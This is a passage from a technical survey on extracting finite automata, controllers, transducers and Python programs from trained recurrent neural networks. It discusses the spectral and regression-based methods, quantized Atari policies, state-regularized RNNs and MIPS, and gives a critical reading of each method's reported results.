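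Truncation can do similar damage. If r = 1, only the first term remains and the automaton outputs 0.5 on every string. If the network output 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the singular values would be 1 and 0.02. Dropping the second would remove everything the network computes about parity, but the mean squared error would be only 0.0001.

### States only up to a change of basis

The extracted automaton has two states. The first always has weight 0.707, and the second has weight 0.424 after an even number of 1s and −0.424 after an odd number, so the states aren't *even* and *odd*. Another automaton, whose states are *even* and *odd*, computes exactly the same function. It starts at (1, 0), swaps the two entries at every `1` and has the end vector (0.2, 0.8).

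For any invertible matrix B, replacing αᵀ by αᵀB, each Mₓ by B⁻¹MₓB, and β by B⁻¹β leaves the value of every string unchanged, because each B in the product cancels with the B⁻¹ next to it. In the example, B = [0.707, 0.707; 1.179, −1.179] turns the first automaton into the second. Conversely, any two smallest automata for the same function differ only by such a B.

A minimal DFA is unique up to the names of its states, so one can ask what a given state stands for. Individual states and arrow weights in a weighted automaton have no such meaning, because a change of basis can alter them without changing the automaton's outputs. The SVD picks one basis, but its choice depends on the prefixes and suffixes the user selected. Every change of basis preserves the number of states, the eigenvalues of each matrix (1 and −1 for M₁ in the example) and which prefixes share a configuration. The network's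 outputs alone determine all of these.

The earlier claim about state maps also holds for weighted automata, with configurations in place of DFA states. If a network and a smallest weighted automaton agree on all strings, a map from the network's hidden states to the automaton's configurations always exists, so its existence is no evidence about how the network works internally.

For one kind of network, the extracted automaton does describe the internal computation. *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2019) shows that on sequences of discrete symbols, weighted automata and second-order networks with linear activation functions can compute the same functions. If g is the identity in the second-order update h′ = g(Wₓh), reading a string multiplies the start vector by the matrix for each symbol in turn. With a linear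 output, the network is a weighted automaton written with column vectors instead of row vectors, and each hidden unit is a state.

If such a network has the minimum number of units, its hidden vector is the automaton's configuration in some basis. Spectral extraction then recovers the network's states up to B. The result doesn't cover the networks that Giles and colleagues trained, which had a sigmoid for g, or LSTMs and GRUs, which are also nonlinear.

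### Extraction from networks that predict the next symbol

Ayache and colleagues used the 48 synthetic problems of PAutomaC, a competition in learning probabilistic machines. The machines behind the problems have 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. Two further data sets contained English verbs, spelled out letter by letter, and fuel-consumption readings from trucks. For each problem they trained a GRU and extracted automata with up to 100 states. They scored these in two ways:

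- **Perplexity ratio.** Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a set of strings. The ratio is 1 when the automaton does as well as the network.
- **NDCG₅** (normalized discounted cumulative gain). This takes the five symbols that the automaton ranks as most likely to come next, adds up the network's probabilities for them with less weight on lower ranks, and divides by the best possible total. A perfect score is 1.

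The perplexity ratio on the competition's test strings was close to 1 for all but two of the synthetic problems. NDCG₅ varied more. It was above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 problems listed in the detailed results and below 0.6 on six. On problem 34, the perplexity ratio was 0.999 but NDCG₅ was 0.57.

The formula for perplexity explains much of this gap, because it weights each string by its probability. A weighted automaton's values can be negative, and on problem 34 the automaton gave 41% of the test strings a negative "probability". Ayache and colleagues replace negative values with 10⁻³⁰ before taking the logarithm. A string with a true probability of one in a million then hardly affects the score, even if the automaton's value for it is far off. They argue that such strings are so unlikely that treating them as impossible is a good approximation. That is reasonable for the total probability,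 but most long strings are individually unlikely, so the ratio is a poor measure of how well the automaton matches the network on them.

Eyraud and Ayache later repeated the experiment with larger GRUs (two layers of 400 units) and up to 3,000 prefixes and suffixes. They also added 14 harder problems from the SPiCe competition, which include natural language, software and biological sequences. Instead of perplexity, they measured the share of prefixes at which the automaton and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol. Sampling the prefixes and suffixes from the network's own predictions, instead of uniformly, cut the average disagreement on the PAutomaC problems from 34% to 26%.

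They write that disagreement was below 20% on a majority of the 62 problems. Their detailed results for automata built from network-sampled prefixes don't support this. On strings sampled from the network, disagreement was below 20% on only 21 problems, all from PAutomaC. On 13 of the 14 SPiCe problems, the automaton and the network disagreed at more than half of the prefixes. These figures somewhat understate the disagreement, since each is the best result from many settings tried on the same evaluation strings.

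For comparison, Eyraud and Ayache trained *n-grams*, which predict the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols, on strings sampled from each network. On the 48 PAutomaC problems, the weighted automaton had better NDCG₅ than the n-gram on 28 but lower disagreement on only 23. The best n was usually 3 or 4, so for many of these networks an n-gram that uses only the last two or three symbols predicts the next output about as well as the extracted automaton does. On the SPiCe problems, the n-grams did clearly better overall.

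The automata are much smaller than the networks, but they aren't easy to read. The best ones had about 175 states on average, which means up to 30,625 weighted transitions for each symbol.

### Does a fast drop in singular values reveal a finite machine?

When Eyraud and Ayache plotted the singular values of each Hankel block, the values fell quickly and then stayed on a long plateau close to 0. On all but one of the 62 problems, only 4 to 46 values stood out. For the PAutomaC problems, this number was often close to the number of states in the machine that had generated the data. By the rank theorem, a finite number of nonzero singular values means that some weighted automaton computes the function. They conclude that trained networks compute something very close to a finite-state machine, even on data that no such machine produced.

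The first of two reasons for doubt comes from their own results. They say that an automaton with only the significant singular values is almost as good as the best one, but on the PAutomaC problems, cutting off at that point raised disagreement by 14 percentage points on average, and by 59 points on problem 47. Small singular values can carry information that matters for predictions, as in the parity example with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49.

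The second is that the drop would occur anyway. For example, suppose a source produces n 0s followed by n 1s with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. No weighted automaton computes these probabilities, because the Hankel matrix has infinite rank, as no suffix completes more than one of the prefixes `0`, `00`, `000` and so on. Yet the part of the matrix for prefixes with d surplus 0s is a copy of the part for d = 0, divided by 2ᵈ. The singular values therefore halve with each additional 0, and at d = 10 they are less than a thousandth of their size at d = 0. A plot would show a fast drop and a long plateau near 0.

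This also affects how to read their follow-up with LSTMs. In theory an LSTM can count, whereas a GRU with finite precision can't count without limit. Eyraud and Ayache observed the same drop in both, which they call an important outcome, but a network that counted perfectly could also produce the drop. Dividing each row by the probability of its prefix would make the test fairer, because it makes all the parts in the example equally large. According to Eyraud and Ayache, Weiss and colleagues filled their table with conditional probabilities in a 2019 extension of their L* method. The extension returns deterministic weighted automata, which are in one state at a time, though some had thousands of states.

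### Searching for counterexamples with regression

The spectral algorithm fixes its prefixes and suffixes in advance and never checks the result. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) adds a check, using Balle and Mohri's weighted version of L*. Its table holds real numbers and is closed when every new row is a weighted sum of existing rows. Because a network's outputs are noisy, the method uses an SVD to test whether this holds closely enough.

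For the equivalence query, Okudono and colleagues fit a function p that predicts the automaton's configuration from the network's hidden state. They use Gaussian process regression, a method that fits smooth curves through known points. The search then goes as follows:

1. Take the most promising string from a queue, starting with the empty string. If the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05, return it as a counterexample.
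2. Otherwise, check p against the strings examined so far and refit it if necessary.
3. If at most M of the examined strings have a predicted configuration close to this one, add each one-symbol extension of the string to the queue. Strings in unexplored areas get priority.
4. Accept the automaton when the queue is empty or the next string has more than 20 symbols.

They trained LSTMs with two layers of 50 units to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states. As a baseline they replaced the regression with a search through all strings in order of length, which gives up after a fixed number of strings without a counterexample. The averages over eight combinations of alphabet size and number of states were:

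| Search | Mean squared error (units of 10⁻⁴) | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 |
| In order, 500 strings | 15.9 | 1,778 |
| In order, 3,000 strings | 5.25 | 5,078 |
| In order, 5,000 strings | 4.21 | 6,549 |

All these errors are small. An error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02 between outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. But the regression had almost no benefit here, since the plain search was slightly more accurate and took about the same time.

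Okudono and colleagues expected the regression to help more when the training data leave out some kinds of strings, because it can avoid wasting time on inputs where the network never learned sensible outputs. In a second experiment, the training strings never returned to a symbol after leaving it, so `aabccc` could occur but `aba` couldn't. They report that regression with M = 2 was the most accurate method overall, but its advantage isn't consistent. Averaged over seven of the eight combinations, its error was 6.2, against 6.1 for the longest plain search, and the running times were again almost equal.

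They also trained a network to score strings of parentheses and digits by nesting depth and to give unbalanced strings a score of 0. No weighted automaton can compute this function. The extracted automata handled nesting up to depth 1 with M = 5 and up to depth 2 with M = 15.

A clearer benefit is that the extracted automata processed strings about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though the networks ran on a GPU and the automata on a CPU.

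The function p is the only part of these spectral methods that uses the network's hidden states. If p accurately predicted configurations on new strings, the hidden state would contain the automaton's configuration in a form that a smooth function can read out. The automaton's basis wouldn't matter, because multiplying the prediction by B converts it to the other basis. But Okudono and colleagues use p only to direct the search, and they report errors only for outputs.

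*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2025) proposes replacing the regression with a partition of the hidden-state space, as in the method of Weiss and colleagues for DFAs. When the automaton and the region machine give a test string different values, the method compares both with the network's value. If the automaton is wrong, the method adds the string's prefixes and suffixes to the Hankel matrix and computes the next automaton from a new SVD. If only the region machine is wrong, it refines the partition.

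Wickramasinghe and colleagues leave the implementation to future work, so they report no accuracies or running times to compare with those of the regression. The proposal also keeps the weak stopping rule of the DFA version, which ignores any string on which the automaton and the region machine give the same wrong value.

### Classifiers that read natural language

Spectral extraction needs a block Hₓ for every symbol x, which makes it difficult when the symbols are words. Eyraud and Ayache left out one SPiCe problem because it had 6,722 symbols. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, built weighted automata by clustering, without a Hankel matrix or an SVD. They ran a text classifier on its training sentences, recorded the class probabilities after every word, and grouped these vectors with k-means. Each cluster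 became a state. The weight of a transition is the share of times that a given word took the network from one cluster to the other.

Most words are rare, which leaves gaps in their matrices. One of Wei and colleagues' data sets, of news titles, has 20,317 different words but only about 206,000 words in total, and they estimate that half of the different words occur no more than about twice. With 40 states, the matrix for such a word has at least 38 rows without data. Wei and colleagues fill a missing row partly from the rows of states with similar class probabilities and partly with a chance of staying in the same state. They also give the automaton some probability of staying in the same state at every word, which preserves information from earlier in the sentence. Finally, they create extra training sentences by replacing words with synonyms or with a placeholder for an unknown word.

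They tested this on two LSTM classifiers, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that detects toxic comments. The share of test sentences on which the automaton predicted the same class as the network was:

| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows filled with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Missing rows filled evenly | 60% | 86% |
| Missing rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
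| Also with a chance of staying put | 82% | 92% |
| Also with extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

Extraction and evaluation took 85 seconds for the news titles and 315 seconds for the comments, so the method works on vocabularies that would be difficult to handle with L* or a Hankel matrix.

The automaton is a weaker guide to how the network processes a sentence. For a rare word, most transitions are guessed from other states rather than observed in the network. The states also reflect only the network's current class probabilities, so two partial sentences with the same probabilities share a state even if the network would respond differently to the next word.

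## Making the network discrete before extraction: game-playing policies and string transducers

One can change the network so that its hidden state takes only finitely many values, or nearly so. These values provide the partition, so a finite-state machine can be extracted directly, without searching for one that fits the trained network. The drawback is that the machine describes the altered network, which may behave differently from the original or produce the same outputs in a different way.

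### Inserting a bottleneck into a trained policy

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made networks that play Atari video games discrete before extracting finite machines from them. Such a network is a *policy*. At each step it receives an observation (here an image of the screen), updates its hidden state and chooses an action. The extracted machine is a *Moore machine*, a finite automaton with an output on each state. Here the outputs are actions such as "up" or "fire". A DFA is a Moore machine whose only outputs are accept and reject.

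Koul and colleagues could not train discrete networks to play Atari well from scratch, so they started from an ordinary trained policy:

1. Run the policy and record its hidden vectors, along with the feature vectors that its image-processing layers compute from each screen.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for each type of vector. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here it also rounds every unit of the code to −1, 0 or 1, so a code with B units has at most 3ᴮ values.
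3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that every hidden vector and feature vector passes through one before the network uses it. With perfect reconstruction, this would change nothing.
4. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network on the recorded games until its action probabilities match those of the original policy.
5. Run the altered network and tabulate its transitions, with a row for each hidden-state code and a column for each observation code.
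6. Minimize the table, and also merge observations that have the same effect in every state.

Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which makes the network hard to train by gradient descent. Koul and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they compute gradients. They also apply the activation function 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x) before rounding. This function is flat around x = 0, which makes it easier for a unit to settle on the middle value.

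The Atari policies had 32 hidden units and the codes had 64 or 128, so the "bottleneck" was wider than the vector it encoded. It restricted only the values each unit could take.

### Tasks with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first used synthetic tasks in which the agent has to identify which of four hidden modes is active at every step. In *Amnesia*, the current observation reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In *Blind*, the observations are uninformative and the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In *Tracker*, an observation reveals the mode only when a new mode begins, so the agent has to remember the mode and count steps.

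With four combinations of code sizes per task, 11 of the 12 extractions returned the true minimal machine, which has 4 states for Amnesia and 10 for each of the others. The exception was Tracker with the smallest codes, where the machine had 50 states and scored 98%. Either autoencoder alone did no harm there, so the loss came from their combined errors. (One entry for Blind must be a misprint, because it lists 5 states before minimization and 10 after.)

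On the Tomita grammars, they used networks with 10 hidden units. Codes of 16 units gave the correct minimal DFA for every grammar except 6. The results for grammars 5 and 6 were:

| Grammar | Original network's accuracy | Code units | Altered network's accuracy | States before minimizing | States after | States in correct DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 8 | 96% | 192 | 115 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 16 | 100% | 316 | 4 | 4 |
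| 6 | 99% | 8 | 98% | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 99% | 16 | 99% | 518 | 11 | 3 |

The 115-state machine for grammar 5 accurately describes the network after the bottleneck had damaged it. The original network made no errors on the 100 test strings, and extraction from the same network with a larger code produced a four-state machine.

Grammar 6 is harder to interpret because the 11-state machine may reproduce a mistake of the original network or contain a new one. The original and the altered network each made one error on 100 strings (99% accuracy), but they may have failed on different strings.

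### Scores and states in Atari games

For the six Atari games, the ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes. The minimized machines scored the same as the altered networks after fine-tuning.

| Game | Original score | Altered, before fine-tuning | Altered, after fine-tuning | States before minimizing | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 |
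| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Koul and colleagues trace the losses to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstruct badly. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The altered network never presses it and runs out of time.

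The scores before fine-tuning are more informative about the original policy. In Pong, Freeway, Bowling and Boxing, the codes preserved almost all the information the policy needed. In Breakout, the altered network lost at least 89% of the score, and most of its later performance came from fine-tuning.

The minimal machines also seemed to show how the policies use memory. In the Pong machine, a given observation always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy needs no memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so its actions follow a fixed sequence regardless of what is on the screen, which they call an *open-loop* policy.

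### Decisions that minimization creates

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that they could not explain how the minimal machines made decisions. Screens from completely different situations in a game led to the same state.

Gaps in the transition table can cause this. The table contains only transitions that occurred in recorded games. Both groups minimized it with Paull and Unger's 1959 algorithm for machines with missing transitions, which can merge two states if no recorded transition shows that they differ.

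Suppose a policy cycles forever through three states, with the actions up, up and down. The screen is always b in the first state, c in the second and a in the third. The first two states have the same action and no screens in common, so the algorithm can merge them. The merged state returns to itself on b and moves to the "down" state on c. The policy plays a fixed cycle, but in the minimal machine the choice of when to go down appears to depend on the screen. The machine also appears to need no memory, because each screen always leads to the same state.

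Danesh and colleagues count *decision points*, states where different observations lead to different next states. Minimization reduced their Boxing machine from 1,274 states, none of them decision points, to 19, all of them decision points.

The Pong results show the same reversal. Koul and colleagues described their Pong policy as purely reactive. For a Pong policy of the same type, Danesh and colleagues found a machine with 383 states and no decision points, so it produces a fixed sequence of actions. They used deterministic games, in which the same actions always produce the same screens. A policy that plays the same game every time can be described equally well as a function of the screen or of time, so we can't tell from the recorded game which description fits the network.

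Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the unminimized machine. They make it readable by drawing each unbranched sequence of states as one arrow, unrolling loops the policy goes through only once, and merging parallel arrows between the same two states. None of this changes the machine's behaviour. At each remaining decision point, they compute which parts of two screens cause the machine to take different branches.

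They then test whether the decision matters. Starting with the least-used branch at a decision point, they redirect it to the most-used one and play the game again. If the score holds up to within a tolerance, they remove the branch permanently. They call this *functional pruning*. For one code size per task, the results were:

| Task | Decision points | After pruning | Score | After pruning | Decision points in minimal machine | Score of minimal machine |
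|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 30 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 2 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 | 19 | 147 |

All seven Atari policies became open-loop without losing points. So did policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart from a random starting position, two decision points remained. Both make sense; for instance, the machine switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity becomes positive.

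The last column supports the explanation that transitions are missing. Minimization should preserve behaviour, but in Lunar Lander, which is also random, the score fell from 204.9 to 147. Chance may account for part of the drop, but a machine that fills gaps in its table arbitrarily would also do worse in situations the recorded games didn't cover.

Pruning reveals more about the game than about the network. In Pong, the reduced machine had one decision point, with three possible loops. The ball starts in a slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the loop the machine followed depended on that position. Removing the decision point did not hurt performance, so the choice of loop had no strategic value. But the network did respond to the ball's position, so the pruned machine describes it less accurately. Danesh and colleagues say that pruning is not meant to preserve equivalence.

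When they tried random versions of the Atari games, different episodes led mostly through different states, so the resulting table was little more than a record of the games played. They suggest that the quantization may be inadequate, or that the policies may store large numbers of fixed action patterns and pick the closest match.

### Networks that choose among learned states

Discreteness can also be part of training. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, add k vectors s₁, …, sₖ to a network, which they call centroids. The network learns them together with its other weights. At each step it computes an ordinary update and then replaces the result with a weighted average of the centroids:

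u = g(h, x)

αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ / τ)

h′ = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and αᵢ is larger when u matches centroid sᵢ more closely. When the *temperature* τ is low, almost all the weight goes to the best match, and when it is high, the weights are nearly equal.

With one hidden unit and centroids at −1 and 1, the formulas simplify to h′ = tanh(u/τ). For u = 0.762, the temperature has this effect:

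| Temperature τ | Weight on centroid 1 | New hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.538 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.821 | 0.642 |
| 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

As τ approaches 0, the hidden state becomes one of the k centroids, and Wang and Niepert prove that the network then behaves as a DFA. If the network instead samples a centroid with probabilities αᵢ, it is a probabilistic automaton. Both results require that nothing bypasses the centroids, so they cover GRUs but not LSTMs, whose cell state bypasses them.

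To extract a DFA, Wang and Niepert run the network, record the centroid with the highest weight at each step, and keep the most frequent transition for each pair of centroid and symbol. With 100-unit GRUs and 50 centroids, this produced the correct minimal DFA for Tomita grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and each network used only as many centroids as its DFA had states. They left out grammars 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU did not reach 100% training accuracy on them within an hour. It would have been useful to test whether centroids help there.

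These experiments used τ = 1, where the theorem offers no guarantee. At that temperature the hidden state can be any mixture of centroids, and the mixture weights can store information. This seems not to have happened on the grammars, since the only mixture weights the paper plots, those for grammar 1, were concentrated on single centroids.

On other tasks the mixtures probably matter. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, trained LSTMs with 100 centroids to recognise handwritten digits one pixel at a time. The error rate was 0.8% with mixtures, 4.1% when the network used only the best-matching centroid, and 6.7% when it used one chosen partly at random. Using a single centroid also makes training more difficult, which may explain some of the difference.

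The LSTMs trained on balanced parentheses show more clearly how an extracted machine can miss what the network computes. The training strings had nesting up to depth 5. On test strings with depth 20 and up to 1,000 symbols, an ordinary LSTM was wrong 54% of the time, while a state-regularized LSTM whose gates could read the cell state was wrong only 2% of the time. The state-regularized LSTM used mainly two centroids, one for accept and one for reject, and kept the nesting depth in its cell state. A machine built from the centroids would have two states and could not track the nesting, because the centroids don't cover the cell state.

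Training with noise has a similar effect but doesn't force the network to use discrete states. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández started one of their noise-trained networks from every point of a cluster and fed it the same symbol, all the resulting vectors fell into a single cluster. This experiment directly tests whether points in the same cluster make the same transition.

### String transducers

A *finite-state transducer* has an output on each transition, so it can rewrite one string as another. Linguists use transducers to inflect words, for example, but writing one for a language's basic inflection can take an expert about forty hours. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, get them from recurrent networks that they train for the purpose:

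1. Align each training pair so that every input symbol has an output, which may be empty or several symbols long. In `run` → `runs`, the final `n` could have the output `ns`.
2. Train an Elman network to predict the output for the next input symbol from that symbol and the current hidden state. A penalty keeps the spectral norm of the update weights small. This is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.
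3. Run the network on the training strings and on synthetic strings, and cluster the hidden vectors with k-means.
4. For each cluster and input symbol, keep the most common transition. If several conflicting transitions are each more frequent than a threshold, train a classifier to split the cluster.
5. Remove unreachable states and minimize.

Ginn and colleagues chose Elman networks because they consider the memory of LSTMs and GRUs harder to convert into finite states. The penalty is meant to make hidden vectors settle near fixed points, but if it is too strong, the network loses information about early symbols, as the untrained network with four tidy clusters did. This matters for inflection because the network reads the grammatical tags first and must retain them until the end of the word.

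They compared the transducers with two classical learners that use no network. OSTIA builds a tree of all the training strings and merges states unless a training example contradicts the merge. DD-OSTIA is a variant that considers states in a different order and can manage with fewer examples. Averaged over languages, the share of held-out words with a completely correct output was:

| Task | Languages | OSTIA | DD-OSTIA | From a network | Range for networks |
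|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 16% | 17% | 76% | 38–99% |
| Pronunciation | 15 | 6% | 9% | 33% | 6–60% |
| Spelling normalization | 7 | 44% | 43% | 51% | 21–80% |

The network method beat both learners on 21 of the 22 inflection languages, all 15 pronunciation languages and four of the seven spelling normalization languages. Spelling normalization converts historical spellings to a standard form, and leaving every word unchanged scores 37%. For Crimean Tatar inflection, the network method reached 89% against 2% for OSTIA. Some of the classical runs hit a one-day time limit, which may have lowered their scores. Two of the inflection languages have only 16 test words each.

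Transducers that linguistics students wrote by hand averaged 90% on inflection. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer matched the handwritten one at 86.5%, but it had 280 states, while the handwritten one had 30.

Pronunciation is harder because the sound of a letter often depends on what follows. The `c` in `cat` and the `c` in `cent` sound different, but a network reading from left to right must produce an output for `c` before it sees the next letter. Ginn and colleagues suggest delaying the output until the next letter is known, or combining a left-to-right reader with a right-to-left one.

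It is less clear which of their changes to the network help. In tests on four data sets, training the network as a classifier or as a predictor of aligned symbol pairs worked about as well as the new objective. Omitting the synthetic strings reduced accuracy on three of the four, by up to 8 percentage points.

These transducers are also meant to perform the task correctly, not to describe the network. For training strings, the transitions carry the correct outputs rather than the network's. Ginn and colleagues choose the number of clusters and the splitting threshold by performance on held-out words, so they prefer a transducer that corrects the network's mistakes to one that reproduces them. Omlin and Giles used the same selection rule, but with training data instead of held-out data.

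### Fidelity to the original network

A bottleneck can produce the structure that the extraction then finds. In the one-number parity network, the sign of the hidden state already separates even from odd. If we insert a bottleneck that replaces negative values with −0.95 and positive values with 0.95, the hidden state has only two possible values, which correspond to the two ranges the original network was using. The altered network gives the same answer as the original on every string.

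The contrived parity network only stores its input, so a bottleneck with two values would erase most of the stored digits and ruin the answers. Fine-tuning could then teach the network to keep track of even and odd in its hidden state. We would extract the correct DFA, and it would match the original network on every string, but fine-tuning would have created the two well-separated states.

The score alone can't distinguish these cases, and two policies with the same score may still choose different actions. A better test is to feed the original and altered policies the same recorded observations and count the steps on which they choose the same action. To check the internal states, one can leave the original network unchanged and use the autoencoder only to assign a code to each hidden vector. If the same code and observation often lead to different next codes, the codes don't work as states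 for the original network.

None of this matters when the extracted machine replaces the network. In planning problems where an agent can't fully observe its surroundings, researchers want a *finite-state controller*, a policy with finitely many memory states. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the quantized bottleneck to produce one, using codes of three units that allow up to 27 memory states. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) also allows rounding to two levels instead of three, which reduces the maximum number of memory states for a code of B units from 3ᴮ to 2ᴮ.

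Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, leave the network unaltered, treat it as a black box and train a controller to imitate it. A planning problem with 1,000 states and a controller with 20 memory states together form a Markov chain (a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities) with 20,000 states, from which a program can calculate the controller's expected reward. They can only estimate the network's own reward by simulation. The calculated reward is therefore a guarantee about the controller, not the network, and it holds however poorly the controller imitates the network.

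## From hidden states to Python code

A state diagram is a clumsy way to describe a network that adds numbers. The diagram needs a separate state for every possible total, and the reader has to notice that all its arrows follow the same rule, which fits on one line of code. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to recover such rules, called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks compute their outputs internally. MIPS trains a recurrent network on a task, translates its hidden vectors into integers or bits, and searches for short formulas that update these values and compute the output. It then puts the formulas into a Python loop.

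L* and the spectral algorithm build their automata from the network's outputs. MIPS uses the hidden vectors, so its programs might describe how the network works as well as what it outputs. But MIPS first selects and simplifies the network, which affects what we can conclude from the program.

### The smallest network that solves the task

In MIPS, one small feedforward network updates the hidden state and another computes the output. MIPS searches over the number of hidden units (1 to 128) and the width (1 to 256) and depth (1 to 3) of each feedforward network, which gives about 75 million combinations. It ranks these by size, giving priority to a shallow output network, then a shallow update network, then few hidden units, then narrow layers.

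For each combination it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random starts. It moves up the ranking in growing steps until a network makes no mistakes on 65,536 test samples. It then uses a binary search to look for the lowest combination in the ranking that still works. The search could miss the true minimum, because a larger network sometimes fails to train where a smaller one succeeds.

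About a quarter of the tasks needed only one hidden unit, and the largest network had 81. The sizes often made sense for the task. For example, to output the number from k steps back, a network needed k + 1 hidden units, one for the current number and one for each of the k before it.

### Five normalizations

Even a minimal network can be hard to read, because its coordinates are arbitrary. If the update is linear, h′ = Wh + Vx + b, a change of basis leaves every output the same, as with a weighted automaton. MIPS uses this freedom to look for a simple version of the network, in five steps:

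1. **Whitening** rescales the hidden vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
2. **Jordan normal form** chooses coordinates in which W is as close to diagonal as possible, so that each hidden unit affects few others.
3. **The Toeplitz step** uses the remaining freedom to simplify V, which determines how the input enters the hidden state.
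4. **De-biasing** moves a constant from the update to the output if W would erase it at the next step anyway.
5. **Quantization** rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of an integer.

The first three steps only change the coordinates. De-biasing can alter the outputs slightly, because it treats directions that W maps nearly to zero as if W mapped them exactly to zero. Quantization changes the network itself.

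A network meant to keep a running total might multiply the old total by 0.9999 before adding each new number. On lists of ten numbers between 0 and 99, its error stays below 0.5, so the rounded outputs are all correct. If it reads a 10 followed by 513 zeros, its total falls to just under 9.5 and it outputs 9. Quantization replaces 0.9999 with 1, so the resulting program outputs 10 however many zeros follow. Because the program corrects the network's error, it doesn't accurately describe how the network behaves on long lists.

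### Hidden values as integers

After normalization, MIPS checks whether the hidden values are evenly spaced. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a single hidden unit with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances from the first value are 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0, and MIPS needs the largest number that divides all of them exactly. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder. Dividing 6.0 by 4.5 leaves 1.5, and dividing 4.5 by 1.5 leaves nothing, so the spacing is 1.5. With an offset of 0.2, the values become integers:

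| Hidden value | Minus 0.2 | Divided by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3.2 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 6.2 | 6.0 | 4 |
| 7.7 | 7.5 | 5 |

The integer 3 is missing because no recorded run produced the value 4.7. The offset is partly a matter of choice. An offset of 1.7 would turn the same values into 0, 1, 3 and 4.

Real hidden values are noisy, so the remainder is rarely exactly 0. Michaud and colleagues stop dividing when the remainder falls below a threshold. They try thresholds between 0.001 and 1 and keep the result with the lowest description length, a score that increases with the size of the integers and the errors.

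With several hidden units, the vectors lie on a lattice, which is a grid that may be stretched or slanted. MIPS applies Euclid's algorithm to the areas or volumes of the cells that the points span until it finds the smallest cell. Many sets of axes can describe the same lattice. On squared paper, steps of (2, 1) and (1, 1) reach every grid point, just as steps of (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. MIPS favors short axes, though the other sets describe the lattice equally well.

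### Hidden values as bits

For some tasks, the hidden vectors form 2, 4, 8 or more tight clusters instead of a lattice, and MIPS labels each cluster with a string of bits. Binary addition is the main example. The network reads two binary numbers, lowest digits first, and outputs the digits of their sum. Its hidden vectors form four clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, which stand for an output bit and a carry bit. With clearer variable names, the extracted program is:

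```
def add(s, t):
    out, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        total = carry + s[i] + t[i]
        out = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = total > 1
        result.append(out)
    return result
```

The symbol `^` means exclusive or, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method that people use on paper. For 7 + 3, or `111` plus `011`, the program runs as follows:

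| Digits of 7 and 3 | Old carry | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
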